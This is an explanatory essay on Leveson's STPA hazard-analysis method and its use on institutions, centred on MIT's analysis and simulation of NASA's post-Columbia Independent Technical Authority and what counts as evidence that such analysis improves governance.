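# System-theoretic hazard analysis as a tool for improving governance, and whether it transfers to AI

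## What STPA is and how it can be applied to an institution

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, in which safety engineers try to work out how an accident could happen before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with students and colleagues in the early 2000s. It is based on her theory of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which holds that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. An analyst maps who or what controls a dangerous process, which orders each controller can give, and what information each receives. The analyst then searches the map for orders that could do harm and for reasons a controller might give them.

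The controller does not have to be a machine. A regulator or a ministry also gives orders, receives reports and acts on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Engineers have therefore used STAMP and STPA on institutions as well as aircraft, and some now want to use them on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, roles, reviews and powers by which companies and states keep AI systems in check. How far to trust such an analysis depends on what the analyst does at each step and on what would count as proof that the analysis improved an institution.

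### Accidents in which nothing broke

Before STPA, engineers doing hazard analysis mostly looked for parts that might break. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Both methods treat an accident as a chain of events. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank whose metal corrodes and weakens after moisture gets in. The tank then bursts under pressure, and fragments hit people or equipment. An engineer who thinks of the accident as a chain will use better metal or add a barrier, and can multiply the probabilities of the links to get the probability of the whole chain.

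The arithmetic holds only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can study the interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software and people do not. A program does what its designers wrote, even in situations they never thought about, rather than wearing out at random.

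The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of an accident in which every component met its specification. The spacecraft's software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (Leveson, 2004), the paper that proposed STAMP, puts the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in the same category. The handbook gives a milder example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move in this way, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing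 and they could not be driven ashore.

Leveson's second complaint, which matters more for institutions, is that a chain of events has no natural beginning, so an investigator has to choose where to stop. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, asked to use the Rozo approach and then typed R into the flight computer. R stood for a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that could link the crew's request to their typing R, each of them logically sufficient. They range from the crew skipping a cross-check, through the charts and the computer using different identifiers, to the lack of a single international standard for navigation databases. When she reviewed the official reports on recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the investigators had stopped once they had assigned blame,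 usually to the operators. Stopping there makes it easy to leave out the errors of managers and standards bodies, which lie further back in the chain.

Her remedy was to treat safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people, programs and devices that should keep a system within its limits fail to do so. Component failure remains in the theory as one of the things to control, which is why Leveson and Thomas call the chain-of-events model a subset of STAMP and say that STAMP omits no causes. This large claim depends on a very broad use of the word "control", which includes spare parts and interlocks, manufacturing procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and even self-interest. Because the term is so broad, the model can cover a ministry. But an investigator can also redescribe almost any accident as inadequate control after the event, so the theory's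 usefulness depends on the procedures people build on it.

### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A *controller* is any person, team, institution or program that acts on something, called the *controlled process*, to keep it within limits. The controller's command is the *control action*, and the information that comes back is *feedback*. The *process model* is what the controller believes about the state of the process. The controller bases its decisions on this model because it has no other access to the facts. The *control algorithm* is the rule that turns those beliefs into commands. In a person, it consists of training, procedure and habit.

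An example in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) shows why the process model needs separate attention. A door covers a high-voltage source, and an automatic controller must cut the power whenever somebody opens it. Leveson argues that the rule should require the power to be off whenever the door is not closed, rather than when the door is open, because the more obvious wording leaves out the case in which the controller does not know whether the door is open. The designer must also decide what the controller does in that case.

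The third case is common in institutions. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) mention a health minister who had received no reports of bad water in a Canadian town, believed the water was better than it was, and made decisions on that basis. They say they assume nothing about how the human mind works. They ask only what information a decision requires and whether it arrives, so they can refer to an institution's process model without implying that the institution has a mind.

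Loops stack on top of one another. A legislature controls an agency through statutes and budgets, the agency controls a company through licences, and the company controls its staff, who control the equipment. Analysts draw all of this as a map called the *control structure*, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. It resembles an organisation chart, but it shows who can act on whom and who learns what. Analysts don't assume that anyone obeys. Pilots can and sometimes should disobey air traffic control, and Leveson and Thomas want the analyst to examine such cases. They also say that drawing the map is sometimes enough to expose a fault, such as a body that gives orders without getting any feedback, or one that gets the feedback but has no power to act on it.

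Dulac and colleagues argue that an institution can be unsafe even when every official does the job reliably. They attribute the opposite view to a school of sociologists who studied "high reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers. Leveson and Dulac (2009) compare the engineers' approach with the sociologists' in *Organization Studies*. Dulac and colleagues' counterexample is the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be sensible in its own setting, but none of these people knew how their choices affected the others'. Likewise, in any institution that divides a task among departments, perfect compliance in every department does not show that the whole is safe.

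### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas set out STPA in four steps.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, usually death or injury, but also a leak of private information or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, under worst-case surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. Hazards are limited to what the designers can influence. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" to describe one, because the description should explain what makes the state unsafe. Inverting each hazard gives a *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must meet. For a public body this first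 step is partly political, because the later steps will not identify a loss that no stakeholder in the room named.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The analyst assigns each controller its responsibilities, then works out which commands it needs to meet them, what information it needs to choose among those commands, and which feedback would supply that information. For example, an aircraft unit that must pulse the brakes during a skid needs the wheel speeds to detect the skid. The same reasoning shows what feedback a regulator should receive.

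In the third step the analyst takes every command and looks for the circumstances in which it would produce a hazard. Such a command is an *unsafe control action*, and there are four ways for it to arise:

1. The controller does not give the command when safety requires it.
2. The controller gives the command when doing so creates a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that would have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
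4. The command stops too soon or goes on too long. This applies only to commands that last for a time.

Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. It may cover every form an error can take, but each entry must also name a context, such as "during a normal takeoff", and an analyst can still fail to think of the context that matters.

The last step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why things would go wrong. Some explain why a controller would act unsafely: it breaks down, follows a bad rule, receives a bad order from another controller, or has a wrong process model. Others explain why a good command would never reach the process or would have no effect on it. Each scenario leads to a requirement that would prevent it.

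The analyst assumes the worst case throughout, and lists an unsafe control action even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard may fail. The drawback is that the list does not include probabilities. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recommends STPA for finding hazards but warns that it does not precisely guide users in assessing, quantifying or mitigating risks. An institution that can carry out only three reforms out of thirty will have to rank them by other means.

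### An invented example: the power to suspend a licence

In this made-up case, a national inspectorate licenses plants that store toxic gas near towns. It cannot run a plant or repair a tank. Its one strong power is to suspend an operating licence. It learns about the plants from an inspection every two years and from whatever the operators choose to send. A ministry above it sets its budget and targets.

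The loss is death or injury among people who live near a plant. The hazard is that a plant holds toxic gas it cannot contain. The plant is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows a leak out to sea and it harms no one. The constraint is therefore that a plant may hold the gas only while it can contain it. The control action to examine is "suspend the licence".

| Way the action becomes unsafe | In the example |
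|---|---|
| Not given | The inspectorate does not suspend the licence of a plant whose tanks have corroded past the limit. |
| Given | The inspectorate suspends a licence, and the crew has to leave the site while full tanks still need cooling. |
| Wrong time | The inspectorate suspends the licence months after the corrosion passed the limit. |
| Wrong duration | The inspectorate lifts the suspension before anyone has checked the repairs. |

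Public argument about a weak regulator tends to focus on the first row and overlook the second, which can reveal a flaw in the statute. If the law allows only a full shutdown, the inspectorate has no safe way to use its power against a plant with full tanks. The fourth row applies because a suspension continues over time. If the analyst had treated "suspend" and "reinstate" as two separate commands, the same fault would have appeared as reinstating too early.

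The next step is to explain why the inspectorate might fail to suspend the licence, which is the failure in the first row. In one scenario, the feedback is missing. A private contractor tests the tanks every spring and this year finds the walls too thin. The law requires the contractor to tell the operator but does not require it to tell anyone else. The inspectorate's file still shows last year's pass, so its officials believe the plant is sound and, given that belief, are right to leave the licence in place.

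In the other scenario, the inspectorate knows the full condition of the tanks. But the plant also makes the chlorine for the region's drinking water, and the ministry judges the inspectorate's director on continuity of supply as well as on safety. No rule sets the wall thickness below which repairs can't wait. The director gives the operator three more months to repair the tanks, and later another three. Here the process model is accurate, so more reporting would not change the outcome. The fault is in the decision rule, which leaves the director to weigh safety against supply without guidance.

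The governance requirement has to address both scenarios. Contractors must send every result below the standard to the inspectorate and the operator at the same time. An official with no responsibility for chlorine supply must then decide in writing, within a fixed number of days, whether to suspend. A reader who doubts either half of the requirement can trace it back through its scenario to the unsafe control action, the hazard and the loss. The requirement also adds a controller and a feedback path to the map, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis with them included. For example, the operator pays the contractors, which might discourage them from reporting bad results.

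Any such requirement rests on assumptions that can stop being true. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers had judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. Over the years its composition and manufacture changed, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to the catalyst. The engineers designing a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. The handbook recommends writing the assumptions down and watching them. A sign that an assumption is weakening is a *leading indicator*, a measurement that changes before risk has risen much and so leaves time to act. In the licence example, the inspectorate might watch how many sites have gone a full year without reporting a poor result.

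To analyse a real institution, Leveson and Thomas start with anonymous interviews of managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. They turn the complaints into requirements, draw the control structure and check who, if anyone, is responsible for each requirement. They apply the formal third and fourth steps of STPA only where these seem useful. Their example is a composite of what they commonly hear in engineering companies. In it, project managers gain more from meeting a deadline than from quality, and hardly anyone supervises contractors. They add that staff often already know the solutions but lack the time to carry them out. STPA is therefore useful for organising what people know, but some of the gaps an analyst reports will have come from the interviews, and a good interviewer might have found them without STPA.

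ICAO found from conference papers on STAMP that people in aviation had mostly applied STPA to technical systems or to whole organisations that run technology, and only very rarely to purely social systems. The invented inspectorate has tanks at the bottom of its map, and their wall thickness can be measured, but an analyst has less concrete information to work with when a body regulates something harder to measure.

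### Related methods and an unsettled name

Three related approaches share STPA's vocabulary. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the STAMP method for an accident that has already happened. The analyst draws the same kind of control structure and asks why each controller's behaviour made sense at the time. Because the analyst already knows which accident to explain, a gap found with CAST is weaker evidence of foresight than one found with STPA, even if the gap is real. STPA requires the analyst to commit to a list of dangers without knowing which will matter.

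Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is used at the start of a project. The analyst reads a written description of how people intend to control a system and looks for missing responsibilities, missing feedback and controllers who might interfere with each other. A draft law or a company's safety policy is roughly this kind of description.

The third related method, STAMP-based organisational risk analysis, includes STPA as part of a broader analysis. As Dulac and colleagues describe it, analysts model the control structure, the constraints that each part has to maintain, the beliefs of the people in control, and the cultural and political setting. They also model the pressures that weaken the structure over time, often using system dynamics, which simulates feedback loops and delays. They then look for two kinds of risk. A single controller may do its job badly, or several controllers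 who share a job may give conflicting orders or each assume that another is doing it.

The early literature does not use these names consistently. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) already uses the abbreviation STPA, but expands it as "STAMP-based Analysis", and applies the method to Ontario's public water system, including the ministries. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues) presents a study of a new NASA safety authority as an approach to modelling organisational culture. Leveson's 2011 book describes the same NASA work as a "STAMP-based" analysis with STPA as one stage. Some of the first governance studies therefore used a STAMP hazard analysis before the name STPA had settled. The procedure also changed. In 2011 STPA had two main steps, and what are now its first two steps were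 treated as preparation. An order that nobody follows was then classed under the first kind of unsafe control action, whereas the 2018 handbook classes it as a loss scenario. These differences make the early studies' counts of risks hard to compare with later ones, but they do not disqualify the studies.

### What "improving governance" could mean

At its weakest, the claim that STPA improved an agency's governance means that the analyst *found a gap*, such as a missing report or a duty that nobody held. This is useful if people inside the institution agree that the gap is real and had not seen it before. The number of gaps is much less useful. An analyst who considers four ways that every command in an institution could be unsafe, and writes several scenarios for each, will produce a long list whatever the state of the institution. The worst-case rule also prevents the analyst from shortening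 the list by removing unlikely scenarios.

A stronger meaning is that the institution changed a rule, a role, a review or a power because of the analysis. Agencies also reform themselves after scandals and budget rounds, so the evidence should include a record linking the change to the finding and some sign that the change was put into practice.

The strongest claim is that *outcomes improved*, meaning that there were fewer losses, or less time spent in hazardous states, than there would have been otherwise. In the example of the invented inspectorate, the analyst found a gap by noticing that test results never reached it. An amended law would be a change, and fewer plants holding gas they cannot contain would be an improved outcome. Evidence of improved outcomes is hard to get because grave accidents are rare and a decade without one may be luck. Dulac and colleagues point out that when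 an organisation cuts its safety work, accidents usually do not follow for a while, so managers conclude that the cuts did no harm. The same delay would hide the benefit of a good reform.

Leveson and Thomas describe the independent technical authority in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as extremely effective in eliminating the accidents it covers for more than fifty years. If they are right, this is outcome evidence for independent technical authorities but not for STPA, because SUBSAFE is decades older than STAMP.

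Leveson's method should still be judged by whether it makes accidents rarer, the standard she applied to older methods. In the preface to her 2011 book, she writes that she lost heart around 2000, when she saw colleagues carrying out careful hazard analyses while accidents went on much as before.

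## NASA's safety authority after the Columbia accident

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. NASA responded by modifying the shuttle and creating a new safety authority. In 2005 NASA asked Leveson's team at MIT to analyze how that authority could fail. This was one of the first STAMP hazard analyses of a real institution, and the team published enough of it for outsiders to follow each step.

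### Safety staff on the programme's payroll

The August 2003 report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) criticised NASA's organisation as well as its hardware. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety staff, so its managers could in effect decide how much checking to buy. The board concluded that these staff had no effective influence during *Columbia*'s last flight because they had no authority independent of the programme.

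NASA's earlier safety organisations had weakened over time. According to CAIB, the agency had a reliability and quality office in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight programme funded it, and by 1963 it no longer appeared on the organisation charts. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA set up a strong system safety programme. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, argue that little of it survived except the name, and that most of the important work had either stopped or gone to contractors. The reforms that followed the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 weakened too. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, blame the same performance pressures and unrealistic expectations for both shuttle accidents. Given this record, anyone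 assessing a new safety body had to ask whether it would still work in ten years as well as whether its design was sound.

The board wanted an independent technical authority with control over the shuttle's technical requirements and *waivers*, which are permissions to proceed when something does not meet a requirement. The model was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, and NASA recruited people who had worked in it.

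NASA called its version the Independent Technical Authority. Individuals held its powers, and it had no department of its own. The Administrator, who heads NASA, delegated the authority to the Chief Engineer, who delegated parts of it to experts called *technical warrant holders*. Each warrant belonged to a named person rather than a post. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter or its propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical standards and approved or refused departures from them. They did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a central pool. On human safety they ranked equal to the programme managers, and headquarters settled disputes between them.

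The warrant holders were too few to follow every technical issue themselves, so they relied on *trusted agents*, engineers around the agency who collected and analysed data for them. In STAMP terms, a warrant holder was a controller, approving or refusing a waiver was one of the main control actions, and the trusted agents supplied much of the feedback.

### From one hazard to 250 risks

NASA was planning an early review of the authority and wanted to know what to measure. The MIT team worked from NASA's March 2005 implementation plan and its members' experience of the agency, so it mostly analysed the authority's design on paper. The authority's own programme in the Chief Engineer's office paid for part of the research.

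Dulac and colleagues described the hazard as "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". By the standards of the 2018 handbook this is a weak description, because "poor" explains no more than "unsafe" would. The explanation comes in the four safety requirements that the team derived from it:

1. Safety comes first in technical decisions.
2. Eminently qualified experts make the technical decisions that affect safety, and the whole workforce can contribute.
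3. Safety analyses exist, and people use them from the earliest design work to the end of the system's life.
4. Staff have ways to express "technical conscience", NASA's term for engineers' concerns about safety, and there is a process for resolving the conflicts that follow.

The third requirement is worded this way in the team's later account, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007). In the 2005 conference paper, the requirement is instead for "credible" decision-making, of which safety analyses are one part, and this would be harder to check. The 2007 version also divides the four requirements into 18 narrower ones, including that technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule.

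The team then drew the control structure for crewed spaceflight, including the new authority, and traced each requirement to the offices responsible for it. In an example from Leveson's 2011 book, the Chief Engineer was responsible for the requirement for up-to-date safety standards, but the discipline warrant holders, their trusted agents, NASA's technical standards programme and the headquarters safety office each had some responsibility for it too. Tracing can reveal requirements that no office is responsible for, as well as those that several offices share.

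The system-theoretic analysis found that NASA's plan for the new authority left some responsibilities unassigned and divided others unclearly. Engineers had to take their concerns to the warrant holders, so they had no one to go to if the concern was about a warrant holder. The plan made nobody responsible for seeing that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses. Much of the hazard analysis work was moving from the safety offices at NASA's field centres to the engineers, but the plan did not make clear who would make sure that it had enough resources, keep the analyses up to date, or check whether an anomaly in flight pointed to a hazard. The plan also did not clearly divide responsibility for standards. The headquarters safety office kept some, including those for conducting hazard analyses, and the new authority took over others. Each side could assume that the other was handling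 a standard, or the two could issue conflicting standards.

These gaps are the most persuasive part of the study. Anyone could check them against the plan, and NASA could have closed most of them by rewriting a few paragraphs. A careful reader might have noticed some of them without STPA, but the tracing makes the analyst ask the same question about every requirement, including the dull ones.

Only after this did the team look for ways in which the authority could do harm. It used four general types of risk:

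1. The authority makes or approves an unsafe decision.
2. It forbids a safe one. Too much caution would hold back NASA's missions and cost the authority its support.
3. It takes too long to decide.
4. It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on how people design, build and operate the spacecraft.

The list is close to the present one, except that it includes the good decision that has no effect, which is now treated as a loss scenario. The team applied the list to each responsibility in the control structure. The Chief Engineer, for example, had to develop and maintain technical standards. There might be no standards, or inadequate ones. Outside pressure might weaken them over the years, or they might stay the same while conditions changed. A warrant holder who ruled on waivers might approve an unsafe one, or might approve designs without checking them until waivers became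 routine. If the rulings took too long, engineers might work around the warrant holder. Leveson also lists reasons why a competent person might approve an unsafe waiver, such as wrong information, pressure from the programme, lack of support from management or too little time.

The full list had about 250 risks, many of them similar because people with related duties produce related risks. The team sorted them into three groups to make the list usable. Immediate concerns were substantial and belonged in the coming review. One was whether NASA's staff would accept the new authority, which could not survive without their support. Longer-term concerns, such as finding good successors for the first warrant holders, would grow over time or could not yet be assessed. The third group held important risks that ordinary processes such as inspections could handle.

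Meanwhile, NASA's own risk specialists had identified about 100 risks through stakeholder interviews and meetings. According to Leveson, the MIT team's 250 risks included all of these, though the team had not seen NASA's list. She attributes a small part of the difference to the MIT map, which included Congress, the White House and the Administrator. She accepts that nobody can tell whether NASA's specialists missed the remaining risks or considered and dropped them. NASA's specialists also had the narrower job of deciding what the review should cover.

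The ratio of 250 to 100 is therefore very weak evidence of which analysis was better. The structured search found everything the specialists had found, which is more informative, although the method's developers made this comparison. Leveson does not say how many of the extra 150 findings NASA's staff recognised as real and new.

### Simulating the authority over time

A control structure shows who controls whom at one moment, but NASA's earlier safety bodies had decayed over years. To study decay, the MIT team added system dynamics, which Jay Forrester had developed at MIT in the 1950s. A system dynamics model has stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and flows, the rates at which they change. Its feedback loops can amplify a change (reinforcing loops) or counteract it (balancing loops). Delays between cause and effect can make the system swing back and forth.

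Dulac and colleagues explain the mathematics with a piece of news spreading among 100 people. If *K* of them know it, the rate at which others learn it is

*K* × (100 − *K*) / 100.

When one person knows, the rate is 0.99 people per unit of time. It rises to 25 when half the people know and falls back to 0.99 when only one person is left to tell. At first, each new person who knows speeds up the spread, which is a reinforcing loop. Later, the shortage of people who haven't heard slows it down, which is a balancing loop. Nobody changes their behaviour, so the rise and fall come entirely from how the two stocks are connected.

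The team's first model of the shuttle programme had only a few feedback loops. In it, successful launches raised expectations and pressure and made managers complacent about safety. Simulated risk rose gradually and unnoticed, fell after an accident, then gradually rose again. The team concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seems to be going best. A larger model drew on accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long association with NASA. In one experiment, the team increased the share of work that NASA gave to contractors. Simulated risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors and integrate their work, then rose steeply.

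For the Independent Technical Authority, the team connected nine submodels:

- the level of risk, including accidents and incidents
- the resources allocated to safety
- the knowledge, skills and number of safety staff
- the ageing and maintenance of the shuttles
- the launch rate
- the amount and quality of safety work
- learning from incidents, and corrective action
- management's perception of success
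- the authority itself, including its credibility, workload and ability to attract good people

The modellers first tested each submodel alone to see whether it behaved sensibly. For instance, with no budget or schedule pressure, the resources submodel should give a constant level of safety resources.

They then ran the whole model 200 times, each time randomly changing the settings that described the authority by up to 30% above or below the baseline. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority succeeded. Its credibility rose quickly to the maximum, then slipped as safety began to look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. It then levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, the authority's credibility rose briefly and then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent.

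The 75% figure depends on the baseline and the 30% range that the modellers chose, so it isn't an estimate of the real authority's chance of success. The simulation also covered 1,000 months, or 83 years, although the government had already decided to retire the shuttle in 2010. Even the successful runs had a serious accident near the end. The 2005 paper attributes it to ageing equipment, but the 2007 report explains that the modellers injected it, so it can't count as a prediction. The important finding is that the same design could end in two very different ways, depending on fairly modest differences in how well NASA supported it.

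The collapse comes from a reinforcing loop. If the authority starts with too few people, too little money or weak support from management, its work suffers and it loses credibility. The best engineers then no longer want to be warrant holders, so the authority's decisions get even worse and it loses more credibility.

When incidents increase, the safety authority's staff at first investigate faster, which keeps the backlog under control. Beyond a certain point, they can keep up only by investigating less thoroughly. Their corrective actions then fix less, more problems recur, and the backlog grows. Working faster is therefore a balancing loop that becomes a reinforcing loop once the staff have no spare capacity. Dulac and colleagues saw this bottleneck as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

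In the simulation, accidents eventually lead NASA to spend more on safety, but by then the safety authority has too little credibility to use the money. Its overloaded staff issue many waivers to keep the shuttle flying. If the real agency worked like this, support in the authority's first years would do far more good than the same support after an accident.

### What to watch, and whom to trust

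Waivers are a poor early warning because they come at the end of this process. In the simulation they accumulate only when risk is already rising fast, which makes them a lagging indicator. The number of incidents under investigation responds sooner. Dulac and colleagues describe it as a promising leading indicator, but in their graph it rises at the same time as risk, so it still gives little advance warning.

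It also depends on people reporting problems to the warrant holders, so a low count could mean that little is going wrong or that nobody is reporting it. Dulac and colleagues suggested comparing the count with NASA's separate database of problem reports. They thought the earliest warning might be a decline in the health of the authority itself. Nobody can measure that directly, but NASA could track the quality of applicants for warrants and the number of holders who left, since engineers know which jobs their colleagues respect.

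The real shuttle programme gives another reason to distrust waiver counts. NASA had appointed an outside Task Group to check its preparations for flying again, and seven members added their own observations to its final report. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, write that after repeated criticism for having too many waivers, the programme had become reluctant to add any and found other ways around its requirements. In February 2005 the fuel tank project announced that it would record its open deficiencies in a "Verification Limitations Document", explaining that no waivers would then be necessary. The number of waivers could therefore stay flat while unmet requirements grew. In the simulation the waiver count lags but is accurate, whereas real staff can change what they call a waiver.

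The MIT team also found that trusted agents were less independent than the design implied. Warrant holders had their own budgets and management chain, which shielded them from a project's deadlines, but trusted agents worked for a project and a warrant holder at the same time. NASA's rules let trusted agents charge their hours on warrant work to the central pool, but they still had project duties. NASA and contractor staff outside the authority did much of the safety analysis, and in the simulation the authority's performance depended heavily on the quality of that analysis.

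So a warrant holder could be free of pressure and still make decisions using information from people who were not. The board had concentrated on who makes the decision. The MIT finding extends the concern about pressure to whoever supplies the controller's process model, and it would apply to almost any regulator. Dulac and colleagues credit the insight to the simulation, but a control structure that showed each trusted agent's two sets of duties would also have revealed the conflict, with much less work.

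### The Constellation model

In 2006 NASA commissioned a second study, for the part of the agency developing new spacecraft to replace the shuttle and return to the Moon under the Constellation programme. The MIT team spoke to 44 NASA employees in 41 interviews over three months, at headquarters and three field centres. The interviewees described the risks that worried them and commented on drafts of the model, which the team kept revising. The team lacked the time and money to generate a full list of risks with STPA, so it took the risks from the interviews. The study therefore demonstrates system dynamics built on a STAMP control structure, but is weaker evidence for STPA itself.

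The model represents schedule pressure with a simple rule:

pressure = *G* × (planned share of work completed − actual share completed).

*G* is how hard managers push when a project falls behind. If it is zero, they do not react. When it is high, people work longer hours, get tired, make mistakes and have to redo work. They also cut corners on safety analyses. A similar rule governs how hard managers push for safety analyses to arrive in time to influence the design.

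| What the team varied | How far | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | *G* from 0 to 10 | Completion time changed by less than 2% and cost changed little, but high pressure greatly reduced safety |
| Priority of safety analyses | The equivalent setting, from 0 to 10 | High priority greatly increased safety and reduced cost, because less work had to be redone |
| Power and status of safety staff | 50% above and below the baseline | More power greatly increased safety and slightly worsened cost and schedule |
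| Reserves | Required work by 25% and resources by 20%, either way | Projects with more slack finished sooner and were safer |
| Changes to requirements | Under 2% every year, or under 20% every five years | Small, frequent changes did almost as much harm as large, rare ones |

In another run, the team assigned highly respected technical leaders to safety jobs. Safety improved greatly, with little effect on cost or schedule. Dulac and colleagues explain that such people produce good analyses on time and that designers listen to them.

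All of these results come from a model, not from measurements of NASA projects. The model's "safety" index combines how many of the hazard analyses influenced the approved design, how many finished designs met all their safety requirements, and how good the analyses were. Dulac and colleagues warn that the index is not proportional to the likelihood of an accident, and advise readers to pay more attention to the direction of an effect than to its size.

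Some of the results also follow almost automatically from the definition of the index, which measures the quality of safety analyses and how much designers use them. Both increase when managers give priority to safety analysis. The reduction in cost is more interesting because cost is not part of the index, but it depends on the modellers' assumptions about how much rework early safety analysis prevents. NASA had not developed a crewed launch and landing system since the 1970s, so there was little recent data to check such assumptions against.

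In the model, safety fell when NASA relied more on support contractors. This was partly because contractors are harder to oversee, and partly because the team assumed that they cost more than civil servants, so the same budget would hire fewer people. Some NASA employees who saw the results disagreed, pointing to the overheads of employing civil servants. The team replied that NASA could easily change that assumption in the model. That is a fair answer for a tool meant to help managers think, but anyone who cites the result should also state the assumption.

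The first shuttle flight after *Columbia* provides some field evidence on schedule pressure. Crippen and colleagues list its official launch dates, which NASA changed more than a dozen times before the launch in July 2005. For most of that period the next date was only months away. Engineers told Crippen and colleagues that they would have chosen different solutions had they known how long the shuttle would be grounded. NASA chose a material for repairing heat tiles because it would be available soon, although nobody thought it was the best one. It also left a heater off the fuel tank in favour of an easier fix, then had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. This fits the model, in which pressure damages the work and saves almost no time. However, this is only one project, and Crippen and colleagues also blame poor planning and missing requirements for the delays.

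### What became of the authority

The original authority did not last long enough to test the simulation. Michael Griffin became NASA Administrator in 2005 and began to redesign the authority. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which was auditing the first plan at the time, reported in August 2005 that the planned structure posed some risks to independence. It made no recommendations about the authority because the design was already changing.

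That November the Inspector General wrote in NASA OIG's *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) that the new version might not be what the accident board had envisioned if it relied on the directors of NASA's field centres for its independence. Centre directors have an institutional job, which includes maintaining engineering standards, but also an interest in their centres' programmes. He wrote that the arrangement would work only if they kept strictly to the institutional job and avoided the informal chains of command that had preceded the *Columbia* accident.

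From 2006 NASA moved technical authority into its existing engineering organisation. It phased out the warrants and gave their powers to the centres' engineering departments and each project's chief engineer. Centre safety offices received similar authority over safety and reliability requirements. NASA also planned a group of senior experts, the Technical Fellows, who would advise across the agency but have no technical authority. Griffin told staff that three parties would certify each flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were sufficient for safe operation, the programme manager that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation that the manager had complied. The engineering and programme chains of command would meet only at the Administrator's office.

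NASA only partly followed the board's organisational recommendations. It kept a technical authority outside the programme manager's chain of command, which was the board's central demand, but gave up the separate corps of warrant holders. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not introduced direct funding or direct reporting lines for the shuttle's safety personnel, contrary to the board's explicit intent. It asked NASA's safety chief to show that oversight was independent by other means, and management agreed to widen its audits.

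It is much less clear that NASA adopted anything from the MIT analysis. The team delivered its recommended changes in the summer of 2005, shortly before NASA replaced the structure it had analysed. Eliminating warrant holders also removed some of the gaps the team had found, such as the lack of a channel for complaints about them. The 2006 arrangement did spread technical decisions among more people, as the team had suggested, but it also gave the authority to engineers who work on the projects, which is hard to reconcile with the team's warning about trusted agents. Griffin said the change was meant to make responsibility for requirements clear. Because the reform agrees with one of the team's findings and conflicts with another, it is poor evidence that NASA was following the analysis.

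This case is evidence that the analysis can find gaps, but not that it changes institutions or improves outcomes. The gaps it found in the written plan were specific and real, and NASA valued the work enough to commission a second study. But there is no record connecting a finding to a change that NASA then put into practice. The shuttle's later safety record doesn't show whether the analysis helped, either. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but NASA had also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and the authority that MIT analysed no longer existed for most of that period.

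In May 2026, NASA announced another change to its chain of command. Its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, and the mission directorates, which run the programmes, would report directly to the Administrator. Centre directors continue to report to Kshatriya. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported new directors at three of the nine centres run by civil servants. Eos' *NASA Announces Realignment Toward Human Spaceflight* describes the reform as a shift of internal authority from the directorates to the centres. NASA's published list of leaders still includes a separate chief of safety and mission assurance.

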